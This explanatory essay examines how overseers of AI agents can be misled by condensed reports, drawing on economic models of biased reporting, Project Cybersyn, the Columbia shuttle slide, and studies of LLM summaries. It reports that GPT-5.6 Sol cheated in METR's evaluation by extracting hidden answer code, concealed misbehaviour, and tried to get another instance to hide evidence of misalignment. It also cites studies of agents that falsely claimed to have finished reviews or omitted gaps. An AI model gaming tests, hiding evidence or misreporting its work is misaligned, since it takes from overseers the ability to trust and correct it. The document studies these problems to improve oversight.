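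METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had evaluated with the same standard software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model does better by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR then calculated the model's time horizon under three ways of scoring such runs.

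| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the range that the tasks measure reliably |

The model's behaviour is the same in all three rows, yet the highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the standard rule put the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Counting the cheating as success gave it a horizon of nearly seven working weeks.

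The rules measure somewhat different things. Scoring cheating as failure measures how long a task the model will finish without cheating, which may be shorter than it could manage if it tried. Scoring it as success measures how well the model can get a task marked as passed by any means. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit of the interval is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding them could also exaggerate the model's ability if it cheats mostly on tasks it cannot solve.

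METR published all three figures and said that it considered none of them robust, so it met both halves of Beer's condition. Repeating only "11.3 hours" leaves out the other two figures and the warning. Besides the scoring rule, the wording of prompts and task instructions may also have mattered, since METR believes it can affect how often a model cheats. METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI to review and approve the text. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information.

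### Formal and real authority

The supervisor has the right to reject the agents' work, but she uses it only when the report gives her a reason to. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish the right to decide (formal authority) from effective control over decisions (real authority). In one of their examples, shareholders formally control the board of directors, but executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp the projects their divisions propose.

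In their model, a superior and a subordinate choose among several projects that at first look the same. With some effort, the superior finds out what every project is worth with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. If she finds out, she picks the project she likes best, which is worth B to her. If only he finds out, he proposes his own favourite, which is worth αB to her on average, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well their interests agree. Her expected payoff is therefore

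E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − the cost of her effort.

She accepts his proposals when uninformed because some projects would do serious harm, so choosing blindly is worse than trusting him. In the simplest version of the model, α is the probability that both prefer the same project, and his favourite is otherwise worth nothing to her. If E is 0.1, e is 0.9 and α is 0.8, she makes her own choice in 10 per cent of cases, approves his proposal in 81 per cent, and does nothing in the remaining 9. She therefore approves something worthless in about 16 per cent of all cases, although she could have overruled him every time.

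If E rose to 0.5, the subordinate would get his way in 45 per cent of cases instead of 81. But a superior overloaded with subordinates has less time to find out about each one, which lowers E. A superior can also start looking too late. Aghion and Tirole mention directors who get involved only when the annual report arrives, and by then usually have to accept it. An overseer who starts looking into a day's work only after she gets the summary is in a similar position.

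Aghion and Tirole also see an advantage in overload. An overloaded superior overrules subordinates less often, which gives them more reason to look for good projects, and Aghion and Tirole argue that in a sense the best organisations are always overloaded. This advantage is doubtful for AI agents, which do not obviously search harder when nobody is likely to overrule them. If they don't, it cannot offset the loss of control.

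Their theory fits the reporting chain imperfectly in one other way. In it, the subordinate has real authority because he knows more about the projects than his superior does. In the reporting chain, the project manager who set up the three statuses also has some control over what the supervisor approves, but knows nothing about the case. Some of the real authority has therefore gone to someone less well informed than the supervisor.

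### Why a biased reporter is vague

So far, nobody in the chain has tried to mislead the supervisor, but economists have also studied reporters who want the reader to act differently than she would if she knew everything. Frechette (2017) sorts the main models by whether the reader can verify what the reporter tells her and whether the reporter has committed in advance to a way of reporting. Without verification or commitment, the report is "cheap talk".

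*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a reporter who wants a different decision from the one the overseer wants will in effect reveal only which of several intervals his observation lies in. Suppose he observes the quality of a day's work on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The overseer reads his report and decides how much freedom to give the agents the next day, on the same scale. She wants the freedom to equal the quality, while he wants it to be higher by a fixed amount b, his bias. Each person's loss is the square of the difference between the freedom she grants and the freedom that person wanted.

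Exact reports cannot stay reliable in this situation. If b is 0.05 and she takes his reports at face value, he will write 0.65 when he sees a quality of 0.60. If she learns to subtract 0.05, he will add more. Vague reports can stay reliable because he can exaggerate only by moving up a whole category, which might lead her to give the agents more freedom than even he wants.

Jiang (2025) argues in *Module 4* that the number of categories must be limited. If different reports lead the overseer to make two different decisions, the reporter is indifferent between those decisions at some level of quality. The decision he wants at that level must therefore lie between them, and so does the decision she wants. Since these preferred decisions are b apart, the two actual decisions must be at least b apart, and only a limited number of them fit on the scale.

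The widths of the categories follow from the same indifference. Let x, y and z be three neighbouring boundaries, in rising order. The overseer's best response to a report that the quality lies between x and y is the midpoint, (x + y)/2, and her best response to the next category up is (y + z)/2. A reporter who sees a quality of exactly y wants her to choose y + b. He must be indifferent between the two reports, so y + b lies halfway between the two midpoints:

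y + b = (x + 2y + z)/4, which gives z − y = (y − x) + 4b.

Every category is therefore wider than the one below it by 4b. If the lowest has width w and there are N categories, they fill the scale when

N·w + 2N(N − 1)·b = 1.

Because w must be greater than zero, 2N(N − 1)·b must be less than 1. With a bias of 0.05, it is 0.6 for three categories and 1.2 for four, so the reporter can send at most three distinct messages. These cover the ranges 0 to 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47 and 0.47 to 1. More than half of all days fall into the top category, so the reports are vaguest where he would like her to think well of the work. Each report carries about 1.4 bits of information at this bias, however long he makes it, and none if the bias is 0.25 or more.

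The reporter gains nothing from this vagueness. As Jiang shows, both sides prefer the version with the most categories, and the reporter would do better still if he could commit to reporting exactly.

Three is also only the maximum. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 4* that every game of this kind has an equilibrium in which the messages mean nothing. Beer's salesman on the beach fits this rather well. As long as head office ignored the forms, Tom lost nothing by making up the answers, and his made-up answers gave head office good reason to ignore the forms.

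The overseer's question can affect how honest the answer is. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods and wants the buyer to take one, but doesn't mind which. The buyer can't believe him when he praises both, but he has no reason to lie about which is better. If he tells her which is better, the chance of a sale rises from one half to two thirds, and both buyer and seller are better off. By the same reasoning, an overseer might get a more honest answer by asking which two tasks to check first than by asking whether the work went well. Wolitzky doubts that such equilibria are robust, since even a slight preference between the goods could change what the seller reports.

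### A report designed to win approval

A reporter who can commit himself in advance can do better without lying. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses the example of a prosecutor who chooses which investigation to run and must by law report its full outcome to a judge. The numbers in the example apply equally to an overseer of AI agents.

Suppose that 30 per cent of an agent's outputs are sound. The overseer knows this, and approves an output if she is at least 50 per cent confident that it is sound. With no report, she rejects everything. With a perfect report, she approves the sound 30 per cent. The company that sells the agent wants as many approvals as possible and gets to design the test. Its best design passes every sound output, along with three-sevenths of the unsound ones.

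Out of 100 outputs, the test then passes all 30 sound ones and 30 of the 70 unsound ones, and fails the other 40. Half of the 60 that pass are sound, which is just enough to make approving them no worse for the overseer than rejecting them. She therefore approves all 60, even though she knows exactly how the test works and that the company designed it to maximise approvals.

The report does not help her. If she had rejected everything, she would have been right about the 70 unsound outputs. With the report, she correctly approves 30 outputs and correctly rejects 40, so she is again right about 70. The report carries about 0.28 bits of information about whether an output is sound, but all the benefit goes to the company.

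The company can get at most 60 approvals because only 30 outputs are sound and at least half of the approved outputs must be sound. In general, the highest possible share of approvals is the share of sound outputs divided by the confidence the overseer requires. If she required 90 per cent confidence, the company could get at most 33 approvals out of 100, and only about three would be for unsound outputs. An overseer who cannot change the test can therefore protect herself by demanding more confidence, as long as the company believes she will stick to it.

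Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the reporter cannot distort or conceal the result once he knows it. Rules fixed in advance can prevent him from doing so, which is why teaching slides from Duke University (2025) apply the model to mandatory accounting standards. Information can then be left out only through the choice of test, so an auditor who compared the company's report with its test results would find nothing missing.

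The assumption of commitment may be less restrictive than it looks. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), the reporter privately runs as many tests as he likes and reveals only the outcomes he chooses, along with the design of the tests that produced them. The reader knows he may be selective, but under a condition the paper identifies, the reporter can still do as well as if he had committed himself. The motivating example is a corporation trying to influence a regulator. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* covers an intermediate case, in which a central bank sometimes issues its official report and sometimes issues whatever message the country's leader wants, and the firms that read it cannot tell which.

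Information can also be left out of a report because nobody collected it. *Communication with endogenous information acquisition* (Pei, 2015) models an adviser who must spend resources to gather information before giving advice. In the model, she always passes on everything she has learned, roughly because she has no reason to gather facts she would withhold. A company that would rather not report how its agents use passwords can likewise decide not to log it.

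### When silence gives the reporter away

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom reached a much more hopeful result in separate papers in 1981. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that they assumed information is verifiable, so a reporter can withhold it but cannot lie. Under the right conditions, the reporter then discloses everything.

Suppose again that the quality of a day's work lies anywhere between 0 and 1. The reporter can prove the true value or stay silent, and he wants the overseer to think as well of the work as possible. If he stayed silent whenever the quality was below 0.5, she would take silence to mean an average quality of 0.25. A reporter with a quality of 0.4 would then do better by proving it. Once everyone above 0.25 does so, silence means 0.125 on average, and those just below 0.25 start to disclose too. This process, which economists call unravelling, repeats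 until only the worst possible value remains hidden, and the overseer can then infer that value from silence.

It requires that providing proof take no money or effort, and that the overseer know which way the reporter wants to sway her. She must also know that he has the information, notice his silence, and draw the right conclusion from it.

If the overseer is unsure whether the reporter has anything to disclose, the process stops early. Suppose that half the time he has no proof to show, whatever the quality. A silent reporter may then be either uninformed or hiding something. The process stops at the quality t where proof and silence would leave the overseer with the same estimate. The average quality given silence is (0.5 + t²/2)/(1 + t), which equals t when t = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. A reporter who knows that the quality is below 0.41 can stay silent, and the overseer will assume it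 is 0.41.

A one-page summary of 12,000 actions falls far short of these conditions. It has to leave out nearly everything, so the supervisor can't treat a failure to mention passwords as evidence that the agent misused them. A blank entry under a fixed heading for passwords used outside an agent's task would be more suspicious, but someone would have had to think of passwords in advance to include that heading.

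### Which assumptions apply to AI summarisers?

All three models assume a reporter who cares what the reader does, but an AI summariser may have no such aim. It may leave out the database login because the prompt did not require it or because there was no room on the page. In that case, the equation for the number of categories does not apply, and the supervisor can't correct for bias by working out what the summary was meant to make her do. Still, it makes little difference to her whether a fault was left out by accident or on purpose.

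The people who set up the summariser may well have aims. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that a sender commits to a way of reporting before learning the facts. This fits the people who set up a summariser better than it fits most human reporters, since a company chooses the model and the prompt before the agents run, and the summariser then applies them to whatever happens. The assumption that the overseer knows the design is more doubtful, because even if she is allowed to read the prompt, she cannot read what the model learned in training.

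An agent's self-report is closer to the case of a biased reporter, because training may have rewarded the agent for work that people approved of. METR noted in its evaluation that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to conceal misbehaviour, and the incidents that OpenAI reported to METR included attempts to instruct another instance of the model to hide evidence of misalignment. This evidence does not establish that the model had a stable preference about what its overseers did, which the economists' equations require.

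Overseers can verify a summary only in part. Aghion and Tirole distinguish hard information, which the receiver can check immediately and without effort or expense, from soft information, which amounts to a suggestion. A summary that links each statement to a line in the raw record comes close to hard information about what it mentions, but the links do not help overseers check what it leaves out.

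Real overseers probably do worse than the ones in these models. Little (2023), a review of formal theories of persuasion, considers only readers who understand the reporter's strategy and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. An overseer who took every pass in the 60 per cent example to mean "sound" would be wrong half the time without knowing it. The theories also need a list of possible states, as counts of variety do. One participant in *Bayesian persuasion*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum about applying the theory to AI, expects listing them to be practically impossible in most cases.

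A summariser without aims has no reason to treat the runs an overseer checks differently from the others, so she can compare a random sample of its summaries with the raw records to estimate how often it leaves out something important. The estimate is much less reliable if a model can tell when someone is checking. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol had substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about its evaluation environment.

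## What happened when human organisations managed through condensed reports?

In 1971 Beer got the chance to design a reporting chain for a national economy. Fernando Flores, an engineer in the government of Chile's new socialist president, Salvador Allende, invited him to apply management cybernetics to the industries the state was taking over. Beer describes the resulting project, Cybersyn, at length in *Brain of the Firm*, but he was its scientific director and had a stake in how it was judged. The historian Eden Medina gives an outsider's account.

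### From factory figures to an index

Cybersyn condensed each important activity in a plant, such as a stock of raw material or a process that might become a bottleneck, into three quantities:

- Actuality: what the plant achieves today.
- Capability: what it could achieve today with the resources and constraints it has.
- Potentiality: what it could achieve if it developed its resources and removed the constraints.

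Dividing actuality by capability gives productivity, and dividing capability by potentiality gives what Beer called latency. Their product is the overall measure of performance.

Suppose a cannery produces 60 tonnes a day, could produce 80 with its present machines, and could produce 100 with a new boiler. Its productivity is 0.75 (60/80), its latency is 0.80 (80/100) and its performance is 0.60 (60/100). A second cannery also produces 60 tonnes a day and could produce 100 with a new boiler, but its present machines can produce no more than 60. Its productivity is 1, its latency is 0.60 and its performance is also 0.60. A manager who saw only the performance figures could not tell that the first cannery needs somebody to find out why it is running a quarter below capacity, while the second needs a new boiler. The productivity and latency figures show the difference.

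The ratios hide the size of a plant, since 6 tonnes out of a possible 8 looks the same as 600 out of 800. Beer wanted this loss because reducing every input to a two-digit ratio let one program process figures from every industry. The ratios also depend on somebody's estimate of capability. If the first cannery claimed that 60 tonnes was its limit, it would look like the second.

### Cyberstride and the operations room

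Chile could not afford a computer for each factory, so plants were to send their daily figures by telex to two mainframes in Santiago. Consultants in London supplied the software, Cyberstride, which processed the figures in three steps.

1. It tested whether a new figure plausibly belonged with the earlier values of the same indicator, using a sample of about sixty.
2. It looked up the stored capability and potentiality, calculated the three ratios, and transformed them to correct for the skew that arises because a ratio cannot exceed 1.
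3. It applied a statistical method, published only in December 1971, to judge whether the indicator was varying by chance, had jumped to a new level or had begun to drift. The filter became more sensitive whenever it detected a change.

If the cannery's productivity usually varied between 0.70 and 0.80, a single reading of 0.72 would produce no message. A run of 0.78, 0.75, 0.73 and 0.71 might produce a warning, although each figure was within the usual range. Beer had developed the approach in the steel industry. *The Cybernetic Brain*, a history of the British cyberneticians, describes two papers from 1953 and 1954 in which he used productivity indices to forecast how long operations in a steel company would take.

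A warning went first to the plant's managers. If the indicator did not recover within a time they had agreed in advance, the system was designed to alert the next level up automatically, then the level above that, in principle up to the minister. Beer designed it this way partly to deal with managers who were "too cocksure, or too lazy, or too corrupt" to report their own trouble. Senior managers would therefore not see most problems, but a plant could not hide a persistent problem from them if an index covered it.

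Beer wanted to avoid creating a vast bureaucracy, so he intended to discard all the data once the filter had processed them. The team kept them for the time being, to compare them with the government's plan. If it had discarded them, nobody could have gone back to check what the filter had screened out as chance.

The operations room was a hexagon ten metres across. Two screens displayed warnings, and people moved the symbols on them by hand because there was no money for a direct link to the computers. Three other screens could show any of 1,200 slides, mostly flow charts with thicker lines for larger flows. People in a meeting called up slides with large knobs in the arms of their chairs. An index screen listed at most thirty titles at a time, so they had to work down from an industry to a company. They could start from a warning, but otherwise they would find only what they thought to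 look for.

### Who chose the indicators?

Teams of operational researchers visited the factories, drew a flow chart of each one and picked the points to measure. Ten or a dozen indicators were enough for a plant. The teams were supposed to draw the chart with the people who worked there and agree the measures with the management, which by then was usually a committee of workers. A factory could also add its own indicators without telling anyone what they measured.

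Beer admits that this did not always happen in the intended spirit. The project had chosen the researchers on professional merit, regardless of their politics. Flores, as a politician, had to avoid accusations of favouritism, whereas Beer wanted the hard work that comes from total commitment. Beer also thought that Chilean professionals without strong left-wing convictions tended to treat workers with some condescension. His admission is more credible because he directed the project and it weakens his own claim that the system belonged to the workers. He does not report in how many factories the workers had a real say.

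Some indicators were also stand-ins for things nobody could measure. Beer had long wanted a measure of social unease, and the best he could find was absenteeism, calculated by comparing the number of people on the payroll with the number present. This would have missed the unease in a factory where people were miserable but turned up every day.

### What was running by 1973?

A temporary version of Cyberstride was working in March 1972. In May it took a week to adjust the program to eight indicators, and by July it was routinely processing thirty, enough for about three plants at ten or twelve indicators each. Yet Beer claims that by late 1972 some 400 enterprises, or about 70 per cent of the "socio-industrial economy", were operating the system through the telex network. Many of these firms must have been connected by telex without having their figures filtered, unless the number of indicators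 had grown more than a hundredfold in a few months.

The permanent version produced its first printout on 11 November 1972, and the operations room was in experimental working order on 10 January 1973. Beer wrote that the room was "a viable transducer" and that only "the linkages" remained to be made, though he acknowledged that it was not running the Chilean economy. His description is generous, because he held elsewhere that information is whatever changes the receiver, and a room without linkages had not yet changed anybody.

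*Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (Medina, 2011) concludes that Cybersyn "was never completely implemented". The coup of 11 September 1973 ended the experiment with cybernetic management (Medina, *Project Cybersyn*). Managers therefore never ran the economy through the indices long enough to show whether the condensed reports left out anything they needed.

### The strike of October 1972

Cybersyn's reputation rests largely on October 1972, when truck owners and other business associations stopped work in protest against the government. Officials used the telex network to coordinate their response, and Beer considered this a success.

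Even on his account, the episode is evidence for the telex network but little evidence about the indices, because the permanent version of Cyberstride had not yet produced a printout. A telex can carry anything someone can type, including a fact that no designer anticipated. Afterwards, ministries and the central bank joined the network, but the government did not extend the filter beyond industry. Beer himself concluded that instant communication brings large gains even when the filtering is crude.

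The strike also exposed a gap in Beer's model of the economy. He had divided industry up by who owned it, and treated distribution as a link between factories and the public. While the owners of that link were on strike, neighbourhood councils and groups of volunteers began to manage supplies themselves. The model had no place for them because their power did not come from ownership. Beer decided that the model needed another level, and sketched a new index for it that would compare the meat a neighbourhood had with what rationing allowed and what people wanted. Without an index for meat, no filter could have warned of a meat shortage. He still thought the first model had been adequate for its original purpose.

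### The slide about Columbia

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and breached the left wing's heat protection, according to the official findings carried by Spaceflight Now. NASA knew about the strike while the crew was in orbit, and a group of engineers called the Debris Assessment Team analysed whether it was dangerous.

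The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reproduces one of the slides on which Boeing engineers condensed their part of the analysis. They had used a model called Crater, which predicts how deeply debris will penetrate the shuttle's protective tiles. The slide had eleven short sentences arranged in six levels, and its main points came in this order:

| Position | Content | What it suggests |
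|---|---|---|
| Title | The test data indicate "conservatism" | The estimate errs on the side of safety |
| First main point | Crater predicted deeper penetration than the tests found | The real damage is probably smaller |
| Further down | Foam with enough mass and speed can get through the coating and do significant damage | The danger is real in some conditions |
| Last line | The foam measured 1,920 cubic inches, against 3 in the tests | The tests may reveal nothing about this strike |

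The slide's last line undermines its title. Crater tended to overestimate the damage from small pieces of foam, but that is no reason to expect it to do the same for a piece 640 times as large. (The Board later put the ratio at 400.) Edward Tufte, an expert on the presentation of information whose analysis the Board used, suggested that the title should have referred to the "irrelevance of two models". He also objected that the slide used "significant" or "significantly" five times, with meanings ranging from a detectable effect to damage that would kill everyone on board.

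The slide included the crucial fact, whereas the billing supervisor's page had left out the password, but it put that fact in the least prominent position, under a title that encouraged the opposite conclusion. The information was then condensed further. The engineers shortened their briefing to fit the schedule, and it still took 40 minutes. The Mission Management Team, which had to decide what to do, spent three minutes on the matter. On tapes of the team's meetings, the Board heard its leader rush towards the conclusion that there was no "safety-of-flight" issue. Managers made no further attempt to examine the wing.

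### How much did the slides matter?

The Board thought it easy to see how a senior manager might read the slide without realising it concerned a threat to life. It called NASA's use of slides in place of technical papers "endemic". Tufte published his analysis on his website (Tufte, 2003, in *Columbia Accident Investigation Board*) and later expanded it into a criticism of technical reporting at NASA and elsewhere.

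But much of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's own evidence points to causes that no slide could have fixed. The Board found that managers had come to regard lost foam as a maintenance problem long before the flight. Foam had struck another shuttle only months earlier, but the reviewers who cleared the next launch merely restated old assessments, and they did not discuss that strike when they cleared Columbia. The pattern was also hard to see in NASA's problem database, which included only the foam strikes that someone had formally declared anomalies.

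During the flight, NASA staff made three requests for pictures of the wing, and the Board counted at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage, according to Spaceflight Now. Managers refused the Debris Assessment Team's request, so the team had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that could have proved it. Engineers at two NASA centres discussed their fears by e-mail, but the messages never reached the Mission Management Team.

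Some managers told the Board that they "couldn't have done anything about it anyway". This belief may have mattered more than the slide's layout. Read correctly, the slide's last line meant that nobody knew how bad the damage was, so the right response was to go and look. But managers who believed they could not help the crew whatever the pictures showed would have made the same decision whether the wing was safe or its condition was unknown. A clearer slide would have made their refusal harder to defend, but there is no way to know whether it would have changed their minds.

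Giving managers the full record would not have solved the problem either. NASA's list of critical items tracked 5,396 hazards. NASA classed 4,222 of them as able to destroy the shuttle and its crew, and had granted waivers for 3,233 of those. More than a third of the waivers had gone ten years without review.

### Loss over several layers

The Board observed that information gets "rolled-up", abbreviated and simplified as it rises through a hierarchy. In *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965), the economist Gordon Tullock had compared this process to the game in which children whisper a message down a line. In a passage quoted by Econlib, he expected error to grow exponentially with the number of people in the chain and the complexity of the message. Downs (1967) argued in *Inside Bureaucracy* that the errors would not be random, because officials prefer to pass on what makes them look good.

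Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, used cumulative loss to explain why firms do not grow for ever. In his model, each layer carries out only part of what the layer above intends, and these fractions multiply. If three layers each pass on 90 per cent, about 73 per cent survives (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The same arithmetic applies to reports going up. If a manager's orders then lose as much on the way down, about 53 per cent survives the round trip.

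The 90 per cent is an illustration, and the multiplication assumes that every layer drops a random tenth of what it receives. If every layer instead drops incidents that cost less than $1,000, and these make up a tenth of the total, the first layer removes them all and 90 per cent still reaches the top. The averages also don't show which facts are lost. Under this rule, managers at the top receive reports of every $50,000 fault but never of a $900 one, however few layers there are.

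It also matters whether the receiver can see that something is missing. Suppose a message that is equally likely to be yes or no passes through three layers, each with a 10 per cent chance of losing it and leaving a visible blank. The manager receives the message 73 per cent of the time and knows when she has not, so she gets 0.73 bits on average. If each layer instead has a 10 per cent chance of reversing the message without anyone noticing, she always receives an answer, and it is right 76 per cent of the time. But she cannot tell when it is wrong, so she gets only about 0.20 bits on average.

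This example also shows that Tullock's wording is inaccurate. The chance of a wrong answer rises from 10 per cent after one layer to 18 after two and 24 after three, then levels off towards 50. The answer's advantage over a guess is what changes exponentially, shrinking by a fifth with each layer.

Later work has made the loss look less inevitable. Calvo and a co-author showed in a theoretical model that loss of control limits a firm's size only if employees know when they are being monitored. If they can't tell, the firm can add layers of management without reaching such a limit. But this result concerns how hard people work. Unpredictable checks may stop a salesman from making up his figures, but they cannot recover a fact his form has no space for.

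Canbäck (2004), in *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size*, used data on American manufacturers to test Williamson's wider theory of why large firms become inefficient. Distorted communication is only one of four causes in that theory; another is the insularity of senior managers. This kind of study can show whether size hurts a firm's performance, but it does not measure how much of a message is lost at each layer.

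### Famous cases and uneventful ones

Cybersyn is well known for its ambition and Columbia for ending in disaster, so they are a poor guide to how often condensed reports fail. If slides had replaced technical papers throughout NASA, managers presumably also relied on them for flights that landed safely. Nobody later checked those slides for a qualification in the last line, and without that comparison it is impossible to say how much the slides added to the risk.

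The Board compared NASA with the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme, which had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Navy did not accept slides as a substitute for completed written work. But it also encouraged dissent, taught its staff about past accidents (including NASA's) and kept responsibility for safety away from the managers who controlled schedules and budgets, so written reports alone cannot explain its record.

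In both cases, people could also communicate outside the official report. Chilean officials could send a telex about something that no index covered. NASA engineers could e-mail colleagues, and a group that studied launch photographs sent digital clips of the foam strike around the agency soon after confirming it. At NASA these routes failed because rank and distance separated the worried engineers from the managers, but they later helped investigators find out who had known what. The billing supervisor has fewer such routes. No human colleague watched the agent open the customer database, so nobody could e-mail her about it.

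## What do AI-written summaries and self-reports omit?

The billing supervisor depends on text that a language model wrote. Both an agent's self-report and a summariser's page can mislead her in three ways. Suppose the record shows that an agent repaired three faults and passed every test it ran, but never ran the tests for refunds.

- Omission: "The agent repaired three faults and its tests passed." This is true, but it hides the gap in the testing.
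- Added content: "The agent repaired three faults and the refund tests passed." Nothing in the record supports the second half.
- Changed strength: "The billing system now works." The passing tests are evidence for this, but not enough evidence.

If the supervisor looks up the claim about refund tests, she will find no evidence for it, and if she looks up "now works", she will find too little. She can't look up what was omitted, because no sentence mentions it.

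### Summaries of scientific papers

Summaries of scientific papers are a good test of whether language models change the strength of a claim, because scientists usually word their conclusions carefully. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries that ten language models wrote of 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They called a conclusion "generalised" if it described a whole category of people or things without saying how many it applied to, stated a past result in the present tense, or recommended an action.

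One of their examples concerns dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The original paper concluded that weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3 70B made all three errors in one sentence when it called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It made the claim stronger by leaving out the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and it described the drug as safe, which the original conclusion did not.

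The 100 medical abstracts show how much the models differed when the prompt simply asked for a summary.

| Text | Number out of 100 with a generalised conclusion |
|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 |
| Claude 2 | 19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 |
| DeepSeek | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 |
| Llama 2 70B | 51 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 |

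Peters and Chin-Yee report that Claude's summaries did not differ significantly from the originals, and they suggest using Claude for summarising. That is fair for Claude 2, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced twice as many generalised conclusions as the abstracts contained. The p-value for that difference (the probability of seeing one at least this large by chance) was 0.064, just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. ChatGPT-4.5 produced one more summary with a generalised conclusion than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, which gave a p-value of 0.047, so its summaries count as significantly broader than the originals.

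The human-written summaries came from NEJM Journal Watch, in which specialists summarise medical research for other specialists. These summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. Summaries of the same articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek had 4.85 times the odds of containing a generalised conclusion that the specialists' summaries had. The paper's abstract describes this as "nearly five times more likely", which is a stronger claim, because odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 20 per cent of the human summaries had a generalised conclusion, 4.85 times the odds would mean about 55 per cent of the models' summaries did, which is less than three times as many.

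Telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies made the odds of a generalised conclusion 1.9 times as high as with a plain request. Generalised conclusions rose from 46 to 87 out of 100 for DeepSeek, but fell from 31 to 24 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Lowering the models' temperature, which controls how random their wording is, from 0.7 to zero cut the odds by 76 per cent.

Peters and Chin-Yee define generalisation broadly. They count a change from "did not result in" to "does not increase", which many readers would accept, and they did not judge whether the broader claims were false. Their results show that models can make this kind of error often, but the tests ran between January 2024 and March 2025, and current models may make it more or less often.

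Peters and Chin-Yee also cite an earlier study of clinical texts that favours the models. It rated summaries by adapted versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 as "preferable to human summaries in terms of completeness and correctness". The two findings are compatible, because a summary can include more of the facts than a doctor's would and still state the conclusion too broadly, and because the clinical study used models adapted to the task.

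### Summaries of agent logs

An agent's log is harder to condense than an abstract, which already states its main point. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), the log of one long task can exceed 100,000 tokens (word fragments, perhaps 75,000 words in total), most of them irrelevant to any given failure. Nothing in the log marks the important lines, such as one where the agent obtained a password.

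Logs also record events that leave no trace in the final files, such as an attempt the agent abandoned. *Atlas* (2026) notes that a researcher may have to search the middle of the log to find such an attempt. An agent that tried to enter the customer database and failed would hand over the same files as one that never tried, so a summariser working from those files would describe both runs in the same way.

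One remedy is to give the summariser fixed fields to fill in. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) uses four: the goal of the task, what the agent explored, what it edited and the path it took. The prompt instructs the summarising model to describe observable actions without inferring whether the work is correct. That rule would have kept the word "complete" out of the summary given to the billing supervisor. But no field covers how the agent gained access to anything, because the summaries are used to predict benchmark scores, and passwords hardly matter for that.

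*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) sets a task closer to the supervisor's job. Its benchmark, AgentMonBench, tests whether a model monitoring software-engineering work can tell if an agent's behaviour matched the requirements and which of the agent's own decisions a user ought to verify. A monitor could cover most of a log and still do badly if it missed those decisions. The benchmark covers only the kinds of decision its designers thought of.

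### Reviews that agents did not finish

Self-reports are easier to test, because researchers can compare an agent's claims with the transcript of its actions. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review collections of files and report how they had scoped the review. The five tasks included a security audit and a check of mathematical proofs, and each collection contained one to four planted defects. All the files fitted into every model's context window (the text it can take in at once), so no model had to skip a file for lack of space.

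Smyth and colleagues counted a file as touched if at least one line unique to it reached the agent. By this lenient standard, agents touched every file in only 366 of 1,140 runs. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged what the agents had reported about the files they didn't touch in the other 774 runs.

| What happened | Runs | Share of planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent touched every file | 366 | 32% |
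| It skipped files and disclosed this | 152 | 77% |
| It skipped files and did not mention it | 213 | 42% |
| It skipped files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58% |

In about 80 per cent of the incomplete runs, the report therefore misled the user, either by leaving out the gap or by making a false claim. The agents that admitted a gap let their users know that the review was unfinished, but they also missed the most defects, partly because admissions were more common in the proof review, where defects were harder to spot.

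Omissions and false claims should be counted separately, because models differ in which they produce. Claude Opus 5 left 61 reviews incomplete. It falsely claimed to have finished 36 of them, but it was never silent about the gap. Grok 4.6 left 82 reviews incomplete, falsely claimed to have finished 8, and said nothing about the gap in 54. Counting both omissions and false claims, Grok 4.6 misled users in 76 per cent of its incomplete reviews and Claude Opus 5 in 59 per cent. A test that counted only false claims would rate Grok 4.6 as far more honest than Claude Opus 5.

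The rates come from long, tedious reviews that Smyth and colleagues designed to be demanding, because smaller collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They are not rates for agent work in general. But the test also missed some shallow work. In 18 per cent of the runs where the agent touched every file, it read less than half of the lines.

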